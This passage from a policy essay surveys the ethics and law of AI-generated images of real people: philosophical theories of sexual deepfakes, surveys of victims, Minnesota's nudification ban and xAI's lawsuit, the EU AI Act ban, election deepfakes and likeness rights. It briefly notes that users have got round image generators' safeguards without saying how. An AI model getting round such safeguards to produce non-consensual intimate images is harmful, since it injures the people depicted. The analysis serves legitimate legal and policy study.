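| Plainly drawn | Probably permissible today | Harm possible | Mostly outside her theory | Weaker objection | Wrong if meant to be her | Not this wrong, if drawn by hand |
| Accidental look-alike | No wrong to her | Harm possible, but unintended | Probably not wrong | Not wrong without intent | Probably not wrong | Not wrong |
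| Dead person | Wrong as part of a practice | Mostly does not apply | Unclear | Depends how long ago she died | Wrong unless she agreed in life | Needs permission, but unclear whose |
| Consent later withdrawn | Consent is not the main issue | Further sharing may harm | Further use suspect | Further sharing wrong | Further sharing wrong | Further use wrong |

The theories disagree most about images that nobody shares. A company can refuse to make such an image without settling that disagreement, because it cannot check what users do with a file after they download it. Even someone who agrees with Story and Jenkins that a truly private image may be harmless has good reason to refuse a stranger who promises to keep the image private.

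Two defences of sexual drawings do little to justify a rule that lets a company's software make sexual images of real people as long as they look drawn. Öhman thought that drawing sexual pictures of women one has met was not a common means of oppression, but the practice would no longer be rare if many people used software to turn women's photographs into cartoon nudes. Kirkpatrick exempts art because the artist's own skill produces it, but here the software does the drawing, working from a photograph of the woman's face.

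Benn discusses accidental look-alikes using an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not depicted him. An invented adult in a synthetic image will often resemble some real person in the same accidental way, and if that were enough to wrong someone, nobody could draw an imagined person without risking it. But the resemblance may not be accidental if the generator learned from thousands of photographs of a celebrity. If a user notices the likeness and adds the real person's name as a caption, the image becomes a picture of an identifiable person.

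The dead cannot consent, and Benn holds that nobody can consent to a sexual image on someone else's behalf. Her view suggests that an actress's heirs could license her face for a new film but not for pornography.

Benn treats making and distributing a sexual image as separate acts that each require consent, so a woman who agreed to both can still stop further distribution. Withdrawing consent later does not mean that making the image was wrong. It is less clear whether the person who made the image must delete it. A company can delete the copy on its servers and refuse further edits, but it cannot delete copies that users have already downloaded.

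### What people object to

Öhman acknowledged that he had no data to support his claim that most people would condemn the secret deepfake. Brigham, Wei, Kohno and Redmiles (2024) have since provided some in *"Violation of my body"*, a study presented at the privacy and security conference SOUPS. They asked 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes made of them without their consent, some of which showed sexual acts. Respondents strongly opposed making such deepfakes and opposed sharing them even more, especially when they were sexual. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought them out. Opinions also varied with the respondent's gender, attitude to sexual consent and relationship to the maker.

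So people object to making these images, not only to sharing them. But the survey cannot show that they would condemn an image that was certain to stay secret. Someone answering a question about a deepfake of herself already knows about it, and she may oppose its creation largely because she expects it to spread. To test whether people object to creation itself, researchers would have to describe an image that nobody could share and ask whether making it was still wrong. Respondents might not believe the description, much as Philosophical Disquisitions did not find the case realistic.

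*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024) reports a larger survey, of more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Of these, 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8 per cent said they had made, shared or otherwise been involved in it. The first figure leaves out anyone who does not know that an image of them exists, and perpetrators may be reluctant to admit their involvement.

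Researchers have found that some victims who do find out leave school or their jobs, and some describe lasting changes in how they behave and whom they trust. In more recent analyses of social media posts, the people who post about making such images are mostly men, while the victims and bystanders who post are mostly women, often from the perpetrators' own circles. These posts are a poor guide to how common each experience is, since people choose whether to post, but they show that victims include many women who are not famous and who may have to keep seeing the person responsible.

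These findings fit the theories based on harm and relationships better than Öhman's example might suggest. The victims researchers can study know that the images exist, and many know who made them. This leaves open whether a secret image wrongs anyone.

### Why privacy and defamation law fit badly

Legislators have mostly used the language of forgery to turn some version of these complaints into law. American statutes refer to "digital forgeries" or to images "indistinguishable" from real recordings, as if the offence were deception. Sobel (2026), in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, argues that this language misdescribes what the laws do. A typical statute also covers images that deceive no one. Jacob Noti-Victor (2025), reviewing an earlier draft of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that these laws generally neither require an intent to deceive nor accept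 a disclaimer as a defence.

That rules out defamation as the explanation, because defamation requires a false statement presented as fact. If a man posts a sexual deepfake under a large caption saying it is fake, he has not claimed that anything happened. Some legal scholars think victims of unlabelled deepfakes would often have a good defamation claim, though.

Privacy law doesn't fit well either. People can sue over the disclosure of true facts about their private lives, but a deepfake reveals nothing true about the woman's body. They can also sue over offensive publicity that gives a false impression, known as false light, but labeling the image as fake can defeat that claim too. The right of publicity lets people control the use of their names and faces, but it usually applies to commercial uses such as advertising. The closest match is appropriation, the use of someone's identity without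 permission, but it generally requires that the user gained some advantage. As Sobel put it in a 2024 draft, the typical deepfake law covers material that "neither discloses true facts nor asserts false ones".

Sobel's explanation is that a photograph records an event, while a deepfake only depicts one. A hidden-camera video is evidence of what someone did, and the law can restrict it for the same reasons it protects other private information. A labelled deepfake is more like a very realistic drawing. Sobel thinks legislators ban it because it is an outrageous way to depict a person, and he wants legislators and judges to be open about that. He thinks they are right to ban it, since pornographic deepfakes do harm whether or not anyone believes they are real.

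Being open about it creates a legal problem in the United States, because the First Amendment makes it very hard to ban expression for being outrageous. In Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988), the Supreme Court considered a magazine advertisement, labelled as a parody, in which a well-known preacher appeared to describe having sex with his mother. The Court refused to let him collect damages for emotional distress, partly because "outrageousness" is so subjective that jurors could use it to punish views they disliked. The Court has also struck down bans on burning the American flag. If a law singles out expression for its content, the government normally has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

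Sobel also compares deepfakes with written sexual fantasies about real people, which American courts generally refuse to treat as crimes, however disturbing they are. This is close to a legal version of Öhman's puzzle. If the state cannot punish a man for writing the fantasy down, it needs to explain why it can punish him for illustrating it. One possible answer is that deepfakes are realistic. Story and Jenkins give this some support when they point out that people find it hard to doubt what they seem to have seen. Courts have also seemed willing to treat morphed images of real children, which are also depictions, as unprotected speech, but the special reasons for protecting children do not apply to adults.

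*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) accepts that AI-generated sexual images cause serious harm, but argues that the First Amendment still protects them because its existing exceptions, including obscenity, do not meaningfully cover them. That may go too far, since a jury could find some of these images obscene. But obscenity would be an odd basis for protecting victims, because whether an image is obscene does not depend on the woman's consent.

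A state could better defend its law by citing the interest Benn and Kirkpatrick describe, a person's interest in deciding whether anyone makes sexual images of her. That interest does not depend on how offended viewers are, so it partly avoids the problem in Falwell. The law would still face demanding review because it would apply only to sexual images. The state would have to explain why control over sexual images matters so much more than control over other images, which is the question Räsänen asks. A ban on publishing the images would also be easier to defend than a ban on making them in private, since almost all the evidence of harm comes from people who found out about the images.

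## Laws on fake sexual images of real people and on the tools that make them

Most laws on fake sexual images punish the people who publish them. England and Wales now also punish people who make them, and in 2026 Minnesota and the European Union banned the tools that make them. The two bans differ most in how they treat a generator that usually refuses to make such images but sometimes makes one. In Minnesota the company is liable for each failure, whereas in the EU its liability depends on whether it took adequate precautions.

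### Publishing an image and making one

The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime in the United States to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent, whether the image is real or forged. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. The act does not prohibit making a forgery of an adult and keeping it.

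Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. A generator that only returns pictures to the person who asked for them probably isn't such a platform. But if a chatbot posts its pictures publicly on a social network, the network has to remove them on request.

In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image without consent has been an offence since January 2024. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it has also been an offence to create one of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody fulfils the request. Prosecutors must show that the person in the image did not consent and that the maker had no reasonable belief that she did, but they don't have to show that the maker planned to share the image or upset anyone. So the man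 in Öhman's example would break this law but not the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The image must look like a photograph or film, so drawings are not covered, but the definition of "intimate" is broad enough to include someone in underwear.

Removal rules can only help once an image is online and somebody has found it. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. "Associated with" is broad, since the sites hosted manipulated images of only eight members, all women. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put links to AI tools next to a politician's biography or portrait. Such a page may lead to abuse even though it contains no fake image to report. Shultz and colleagues therefore want the EU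 to regulate the tools and the businesses that support them, including app stores and payment companies.

### Morphed images of real children

American law is stricter about fake images of real children. The federal definition of child pornography includes morphed images of identifiable minors. The Supreme Court did not rule on that part of the definition in Free Speech Coalition because nobody had challenged it, and remarked only that such images affect the interests of real children. Several federal appeals courts have since upheld the ban, though they disagree about why.

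In United States v. Hotaling (2011), the Second Circuit considered images that combined real girls' faces with adult women's bodies. The defendant argued that no child had taken part in any sexual conduct, but the court held that the First Amendment did not protect the images, because the girls were recognisable and the images put their reputations and wellbeing at risk. The Fifth Circuit took the same view in United States v. Mecham (2020).

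The Eighth Circuit was more cautious in United States v. Anderson (2014). It did not treat the image as automatically unprotected, because no child had been abused to make it. The court applied strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that restrict expression because of its content. It upheld the conviction because protecting a real child from the harm of such an image was a compelling interest and the judges saw no narrower way to do it.

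Good motives are not necessarily a defence. Dean Boland, a lawyer who testified as an expert witness, altered innocent stock photographs of two girls to show courts how hard it was to tell real images from fake ones. The girls' families sued, and in Doe v. Boland (2012) the Sixth Circuit upheld damages of $300,000. Anyone who tests image generators for safety has reason to worry about this ruling, since a test can also produce an illegal image.

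The Eighth Circuit is now hearing the challenge to Minnesota's ban. The court's decision in Anderson helps the state by showing that a ban on fake images can survive strict scrutiny even if nobody was abused to make them. But the interest in that case was protecting children, and Minnesota's law also covers adults.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's legislature passed HF 1606, "Prohibition on Nudification Technology", almost unanimously in the spring of 2026, and the law took effect on 1 August. It applies to website operators, software developers and others who let users create realistic images showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original photo did not show, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a user to access, download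 or use a service for this purpose, according to Kosseff's *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026).

Three features make the law unusually broad.

The Minnesota law imposes strict liability, so the state does not have to prove that the company knew about the image, wanted users to make such images or was careless. Suppose a generator receives 100,000 requests a year from Minnesota that would break the law, and blocks 99.9 per cent of them. The 100 it misses could cost the company up to $50 million. A court could impose much less, but the company can't rule out the maximum through better filters unless they are perfect.

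Consent makes no difference either. A company would break the law by making a nude portrait of an adult who uploads her own photograph and asks for one. A rule that ignores consent is simpler to enforce, because a company cannot easily tell whether the person uploading a photograph is the person in it, and a man who wants a nude image of a colleague will falsely tick a box saying that she agreed. But the rule also takes a choice away from adults who do agree.

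The list of intimate parts comes from the state's law on sexual offences and includes the groin, inner thigh and buttocks as well as the genitals and breasts. It was written for unwanted touching, where it makes sense. Applied to pictures, it could cover an edit that swaps a woman's trousers for shorts or a swimsuit. Women whose colleagues make such pictures of them may well want the law to cover this, but it could also create legal risk for a clothing shop that offers virtual try-ons of swimwear.

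### X.AI v. Ellison

xAI, whose Grok chatbot has an image tool called Grok Imagine, sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, to stop the state enforcing the law against it. The company filed its emergency motion on 29 July, three days before the law took effect and nearly three months after the governor signed it.

On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to issue a temporary restraining order in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026). He wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". He had asked the two sides to agree on how to preserve the status quo while he considered the case, but they could not, so he set a hearing for 19 August.

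In September he also denied a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would have suspended enforcement during the lawsuit. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, and again that it had waited too long. Both denials were mainly about urgency, and other companies can learn little from them about whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction in a single sentence. Judges deciding whether to suspend a law normally consider how likely the challenger is to win, so the order suggests that they saw some merit in xAI's case. With no reasons given, it is hard to read more into it than that. The appeal was still pending in early November. It is also unclear whom the order protects. MPR News reports that it puts the law on hold, but xAI had originally asked only for protection for itself, so another company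 would be unwise to assume that Minnesota can't enforce the law against it.

xAI argues that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. It disputes that it was slow to sue, and says that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. It has also begun suing users who, it alleges, got round those protections, which fits its view that the person who abuses a tool should answer for the result. Minnesota says it acted against a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material generated by products such as Grok Imagine. That is a strong reason for a law about children, but it doesn't explain why the same rule should apply to a consenting adult.

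xAI can consistently claim that its protections work well and that a law against failures would be costly, because under strict liability even a company with excellent protections pays for the rare failure.

Kosseff thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The most useful precedent is Smith v. California (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers would protect themselves by selling only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to many lawful ones. A company liable for $500,000 per mistake has a similar incentive, and might make its image generator refuse holiday photographs, medical illustrations or any edit to a picture of a person in light clothing.

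Minnesota could answer that a generator is not much like a bookshop. A bookseller passes on what other people wrote, whereas the company's own software makes the picture. The company can also check every picture automatically before anyone sees it, which no bookseller could do with every book. I find this a fairly persuasive reason to demand more care from generators than from bookshops, but it doesn't justify ignoring how much care a company took. A classifier's score is an estimate, so a company can check a picture, get the wrong score and still not know what the picture shows.

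HF 1606's lack of a consent test may be harder to defend. In State v. Casillas (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing real intimate images under strict scrutiny, but that law applies only if the person sharing the image knew, or should have known, that the person shown did not consent. Under strict scrutiny, xAI can also point to less restrictive alternatives, including one the EU has now enacted.

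Section 230 overrides many state laws that would hold internet companies responsible for what users post, but courts have not settled whether a picture that a company's software makes from a user's prompt counts as the user's content or the company's.

### The European ban

The EU put its ban in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament approved the change in June 2026, by 423 votes to 57, as part of a package meant mainly to simplify the act, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies then had until 2 December to comply.

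The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two entries to the list of banned practices in Article 5. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, as Directive 2011/93 defines it.

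Because point (bb) uses the directive's definition, it covers realistic images of children who do not exist. The directive's optional exemption for private images applies only to punishing users, so a country could decline to prosecute someone for a private image while the company that supplied the generator still faced a fine.

Point (bb) has an exception for people whom national law recognises as acting with a legal right, such as police investigating a crime. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, mention testing whether a system complies with the ban. A safety team in Europe may therefore have a defence that Boland lacked, but only if its country's law provides one.

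### When a company is responsible

The ban applies when a provider puts a system on the EU market or into service. A company may therefore develop a model that can make such images, as long as it adds safeguards before release.

A provider breaks the law if making the banned images is the system's intended purpose. This catches the typical nudification app, and no filter would rescue it. General-purpose generators have other purposes, and for these a regulator has to establish more:

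- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the banned images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

A single result that nobody can obtain again would probably not count as reproducible, but a failure that many users can repeat with ordinary prompts would, and the provider would then have to defend its safeguards. If those are inadequate, the ban covers only the part of the system that generates the prohibited content, according to Köver (2026) in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. A chatbot could presumably stay on the market with its image tool switched off or repaired.

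Recital 12's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs with classifiers, restricting use, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Most large companies already do several of these. To be adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of banned images, taking into account known ways of misusing such systems.

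Under this standard, safeguards that were adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028, because the state of the art changes. "Demonstrably" means that a company needs test results to show a regulator, not just a written policy. The duty to correct misuse continues after release, so a provider that learns of a way round its safeguards has to respond. Köver notes that people can still get round the blocks at OpenAI and Google. These workarounds don't automatically put either company in breach, but ignoring reports of them might.

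Nobody has set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently". The miss rates that OpenAI published for Images 2.0 cover violations of every kind, and neither the article nor the recital indicates whether such rates would be good enough for intimate images. Article 5 also requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction. A court would give more weight to the article. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the bans apply are open for comment until 8 January 2027 and could still change.

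Open-weight models are harder to fit into this scheme. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but wanted lawmakers to exempt legitimate uses. The group also warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver, it thought such liability would hold back research and leave the market to a few large companies.

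Lawmakers partly addressed this concern. What counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, so nobody expects a developer to recall files from other people's computers. Someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the modified version, which is treated as a new system. The difficult case is a model whose safeguards anyone can switch off in a minute. If switching them off doesn't count as a "significant technical modification", the original developer could still be liable.

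The ban treats people who use a system differently from those who supply it. It covers a user, or "deployer", only if they use the system for the purpose of making the banned images. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected generator to draw furniture does not violate the ban, and neither does one that gets a nude image by accident.

Stanciuc writes that the AI Act also covers anyone who uses an app to make these images, but that is probably too broad, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is therefore a matter for national criminal law. A separate EU directive on violence against women requires countries to criminalise making and then publishing sexually explicit deepfakes by June 2027, but it does not require them to punish someone who only makes one.

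### What counts as an intimate image

The ban on intimate images covers only realistic ones. According to the recitals, an image is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way, even if the setting is absurd or the body doesn't match the person's real one. This definition would include a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon, but it excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

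Labelling an image as fake doesn't seem to matter under the EU ban, because the definition concerns how the person looks, not whether a viewer is fooled. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that being transparent about such content is "not nearly enough". This approach fits theories such as Benn's and Kirkpatrick's, on which labelling a fake doesn't remove the wrong. It also avoids the mismatch that Sobel found in American laws on "digital forgeries".

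The list of intimate parts is narrower than Minnesota's, covering only the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban does not cover partly nude images that show none of these parts and no sexual activity. This law therefore allows someone to edit a picture of a colleague to put her in a bikini without asking her, even if it humiliates her. She may still have a remedy under national laws on privacy or the use of her image.

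Consent has to be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the generation or manipulation itself. Agreeing to a website's terms of service would clearly fall short, as Benn argued it should. A company may offer a tool for making intimate images of people who agree, but it needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their agreement. A checkbox where the user promises that the woman in the photograph consented would hardly be reliable, because the promise doesn't come from her. The recitals also allow for medical uses, including the treatment of patients who cannot consent in an emergency.

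Article 5(1b) excludes edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor alter the nature of the sexual activity shown. The recitals' examples are changing the background, adding a heading and improving the contrast. The exclusion applies only to point (ba), so it does not protect someone who edits CSAM.

Read literally, this exclusion could seem to cover face swaps, because putting a woman's face on a performer's body in an existing video exposes nothing new and doesn't change the activity. A provider might therefore argue that its system doesn't "manipulate" anything in the legal sense. That argument should fail, because the system still *generates* a realistic video of an identifiable person engaged in sexual activity, as point (ba) describes. The final guidelines could usefully say so. Minnesota's wording avoids the problem by comparing the result with the original picture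 of the person shown.

### Penalties and enforcement

The largest fine under the EU ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million, but a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. In Minnesota, the same small business could owe more than that for a single image. The EU's lower cap makes much more sense for a start-up that made an honest mistake than for a company whose whole business is illegal.

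National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office. Germany's authority is the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver. The AI Office alone is responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so it would probably handle a case against Grok or ChatGPT. People can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

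The ban may be harder to enforce against small, specialised sites than against large companies. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries when the ban took effect. Outsiders cannot verify what safeguards a site has, so some may have been operating legally, but it would be surprising if many had a reliable system for checking consent. The European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how such apps reach users through their services and what they have done to prevent it. Pressure on these companies may achieve more than fines on a business that can move to another country and reopen under a new name.

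### The choices side by side

A company writing its own content specification has to make the same choices as the two legislatures. It can't avoid a choice by leaving a term undefined, because the outputs of its classifiers will then determine what the term covers in each case.

| Choice | Minnesota: HF 1606 | EU: AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the person be identifiable? | Yes | Yes for intimate images; no for CSAM |
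| Must the image look real? | Yes | Yes for intimate images, but the setting need not; CSAM follows the 2011 directive |
| Which body parts count? | Genitals, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breasts | Genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts; sexual activity also counts |
| Does consent make it lawful? | No | Yes for intimate images, if explicit and specific; no for CSAM |
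| Must the company know? | No | No, but the outcome must be intended or reasonably foreseeable |
| Do safeguards protect the company? | Not if an image gets through | Yes, if they are reasonable and adequate and the system is not intended for banned images |

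## Non-sexual images of real people

The EU's new ban allows a generator to make an intimate image of someone only with that person's explicit consent. A company that applied the same rule to every picture of a real person would forbid almost every political cartoon, because politicians rarely agree to be mocked, especially those with the most to hide. Journalists, biographers and historians also need pictures of people who never consented.

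The argument for requiring consent is weaker when the picture is not sexual. The theories that best explain what is wrong with a fake sexual image depend on a person's authority over her own sexual life, and respecting that authority restricts public debate very little. A finance minister has no comparable authority over whether people show him pouring banknotes down a drain. A lifelike version of that picture might still be a wrong under Kirkpatrick's comparison with a forged cheque, but it would be a small one, and the public's interest in criticising ministers could easily outweigh it.

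### What can still go wrong

A realistic picture of a candidate pocketing an envelope of cash could change votes before anyone corrects it. The law professor Jennifer Rothman (2026) points out in *Reframing Deepfakes* that convincing fakes also undermine genuine recordings as evidence, including in court. Fake advertisements have used the same realism to show Tom Hanks endorsing a dental plan and Taylor Swift selling cookware.

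Other harms don't require anyone to believe the picture. In *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, an interview with Rothman, Popp mentions pupils in the Philadelphia area who secretly uploaded photographs of their teachers to Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, to make mocking videos. A violent scene can be worse, particularly if someone sends it as a threat to the person it shows. But if a cartoonist drew a rival knocking out a president in a boxing ring, readers would take it as a comment on an election. Whether a violent picture is harmful depends mostly on who it shows and what the user does with it, and a generator has little information about what the user will do.

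### Rothman's four classes

Rothman calls something a deepfake if it appears to be an authentic recording of a person but isn't, whether or not it fools anyone. She then asks whether the person shown authorised it and whether it deceives the public.

| Class | Example | What Rothman recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | The Tom Hanks dental advertisement | Legal claims for the person shown, with room for commentary and storytelling that deceive nobody |
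| Authorised | Eminem dancing with a younger version of himself in a music video | Allow it unless it deceives the public |
| Deceptively authorised | Voice clones sold to customers, made from recordings that actors had supplied for research only | Treat it like an unauthorised fake, and consider limits on who can give permission and for how long |
| Fictional | Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" | Allow it if it is disclosed or obvious; regulate it if people are likely to think she is real |

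The deceptively authorised class covers fakes of people who gave permission for something else or whose rights belong to someone else. A parent might sign away a child's likeness, or a social network might claim in its terms of service the right to adapt every photo its users upload. Rothman thinks these fakes harm the person shown as much as unauthorised ones do.

Rothman's fictional class consists of imagined people. Nobody in these images can suffer, so she would regulate them only to protect the public. An invented family is harmless in a brochure, for example, but not in an appeal for donations that presents them as real flood victims. Rothman doesn't think the law should protect actors from losing work to invented people, just as it doesn't protect them from losing work to reality television. But a performer may have a claim if an invented face looks too much like their own.

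The classes are less helpful for pictures that are unauthorised but deceive nobody, such as an obvious parody of a president or the pupils' video of their teacher. Rothman says that some such fakes deserve protection, especially political commentary, but she does not cover the free-speech defences in her lecture. American courts have partly settled which fakes to protect by asking whether the person is a public figure.

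### Defamation, parody and publicity

A picture passed off as real can count as the false statement of fact that defamation requires. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Someone who fabricates a picture of an official with an envelope of cash and passes it off as real knows it is false, but someone who reposts it may not know.

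A parody makes no factual claim that a court can test. In Hustler v. Falwell, the jury rejected a preacher's libel claim over a parody advertisement because no reasonable reader would have believed the ad. The Supreme Court held that a public figure who sues for emotional distress must also show a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly. The Court pointed to the long history of political cartoons, which are often deliberately cruel.

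That rule protects satire of public figures, so the teacher is in a better legal position than the preacher was. Rothman told Popp that such a teacher might sue for emotional distress, defamation or the use of her identity. But few teachers will hire a lawyer to sue a pupil, and even if one wins, other people may have reposted the video.

The right of publicity is the main remedy for false endorsement. Almost every US state recognises some version of it, and California's common-law version covers more than commercial uses. In one well-known case, the actors George Wendt and John Ratzenberger sued over robots in airport bars modelled on their characters from the sitcom *Cheers*. The Ninth Circuit held that a jury should decide whether the robots looked like the actors, even though the studio owned the characters. An AI company that licenses a film character may therefore also need the actor's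 permission. Rothman mainly criticises publicity law for doing nothing about fakes that deceive the public with the right holder's approval.

All these claims apply more readily to the person who publishes a fake than to the company whose software made it. According to Rothman, OpenAI's defence to defamation claims is that it only helps people create things and that someone else is the bad actor. Some claimants may reply that a generator without protections against such uses is negligently designed, but courts have only begun to consider this argument.

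### Election fakes

Minnesota made it a crime in 2023 to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election, if the aim is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The fake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. A state or local candidate who breaks this law forfeits the nomination or office.

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law. In July 2024 Kohls had posted an AI-generated video of Kamala Harris making statements she never made, labelled as a parody. Elon Musk shared it without the label, and Franson shared Musk's post. The Eighth Circuit ruled on their appeal in Kohls v. Ellison in February 2026, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reprints much of the opinion. The court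 held that Kohls had no standing to sue, because a labelled parody is not a deepfake under the law and he hadn't shown that the law deterred other people from sharing his work. Franson could sue, since the unlabelled copy arguably was a deepfake. But she had voted for the law and then waited sixteen months to challenge it, so the court refused to suspend it. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

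Removing the label could thus have made the lawful video criminal. Labels in captions are easily lost when people repost a picture. A visible label that the generator puts inside the picture lasts longer, although people can crop it out.

In 2025, a federal court struck down a California law on election deepfakes in Kohls v. Bonta. Rothman notes that this was partly because the law covered too little of the problem and discriminated between viewpoints. It targeted fakes likely to damage a candidate, but not flattering ones. A company that refuses only unflattering pictures of politicians would discriminate between viewpoints in the same way.

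### Two proposals for a right to one's likeness

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give everyone a federal right over "digital replicas", which are highly realistic, computer-generated versions of their face or voice. People could sue anyone who knowingly published a replica of them without permission. The bill exempts news, commentary, satire and parody. It also exempts documentary and biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless viewers would think the person really took part. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas, so the sponsors also treat consent as far more important for sexual images.

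The bill would require little of most image generators. It would shield a company that offers a tool for making replicas, unless the tool is mainly designed or useful for copying specific people without permission, or the company promotes it for that purpose.

*The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. The bill expressly exempts satire, so the danger lies mostly in enforcement. A platform is safe if it removes a picture after a complaint, but if it leaves the picture up, it risks a court deciding that the picture isn't satire. The sponsors added a way for users to contest removals, according to Senator Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. That helps,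 but satire about current news may be out of date by the time it is restored.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, as Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight reports. On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz asked whether the bill might cover the AI videos that President Trump shares or satire from The Onion. The bill can still go to an ordinary vote, but unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

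Denmark's government proposed a similar right in October 2026. Its bill would ban people from sharing lifelike digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a picture of Stampe herself into a video. *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026) describes the measure as a copyright-based tool that lets individuals demand removals under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Olson calls it a law, but it is unclear whether parliament has given final approval. A 2025 draft exempted caricature, satire and parody unless they were seriously harmful misinformation.

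### The dead

Historians need pictures of dead people, who cannot consent to them. The dead cannot be embarrassed or lose work, and American defamation law doesn't protect them. Rothman instead considers the interests of the living, who may care how they are portrayed after death, and of relatives, who may find a lifelike imitation distressing.

State laws on the dead mostly protect commercial value. California's covers only people whose identities had commercial value when they died, and New York's rule on digital replicas covers only performers. The NO FAKES bill would protect everyone for ten years after death. The right holder could then renew the right in five-year steps, up to seventy years after death, by showing recent authorised public use of the person's face or voice. This favours estates that keep licensing such uses. A family that wants a dead relative left in peace could lose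 control after ten years because it had licensed nothing.

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it initially let users make videos of historical figures without permission from their estates, and some users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October, the company paused depictions of King at his estate's request and said representatives of other deceased figures could also ask for them to be excluded. The pause spared King's family more such videos, but it also kept teachers from making respectful scenes of him in the civil rights movement. A rule against degrading scenes would have restricted historical depictions less, though it would have been harder to enforce than a block on one man.

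### Four rules a generator could adopt

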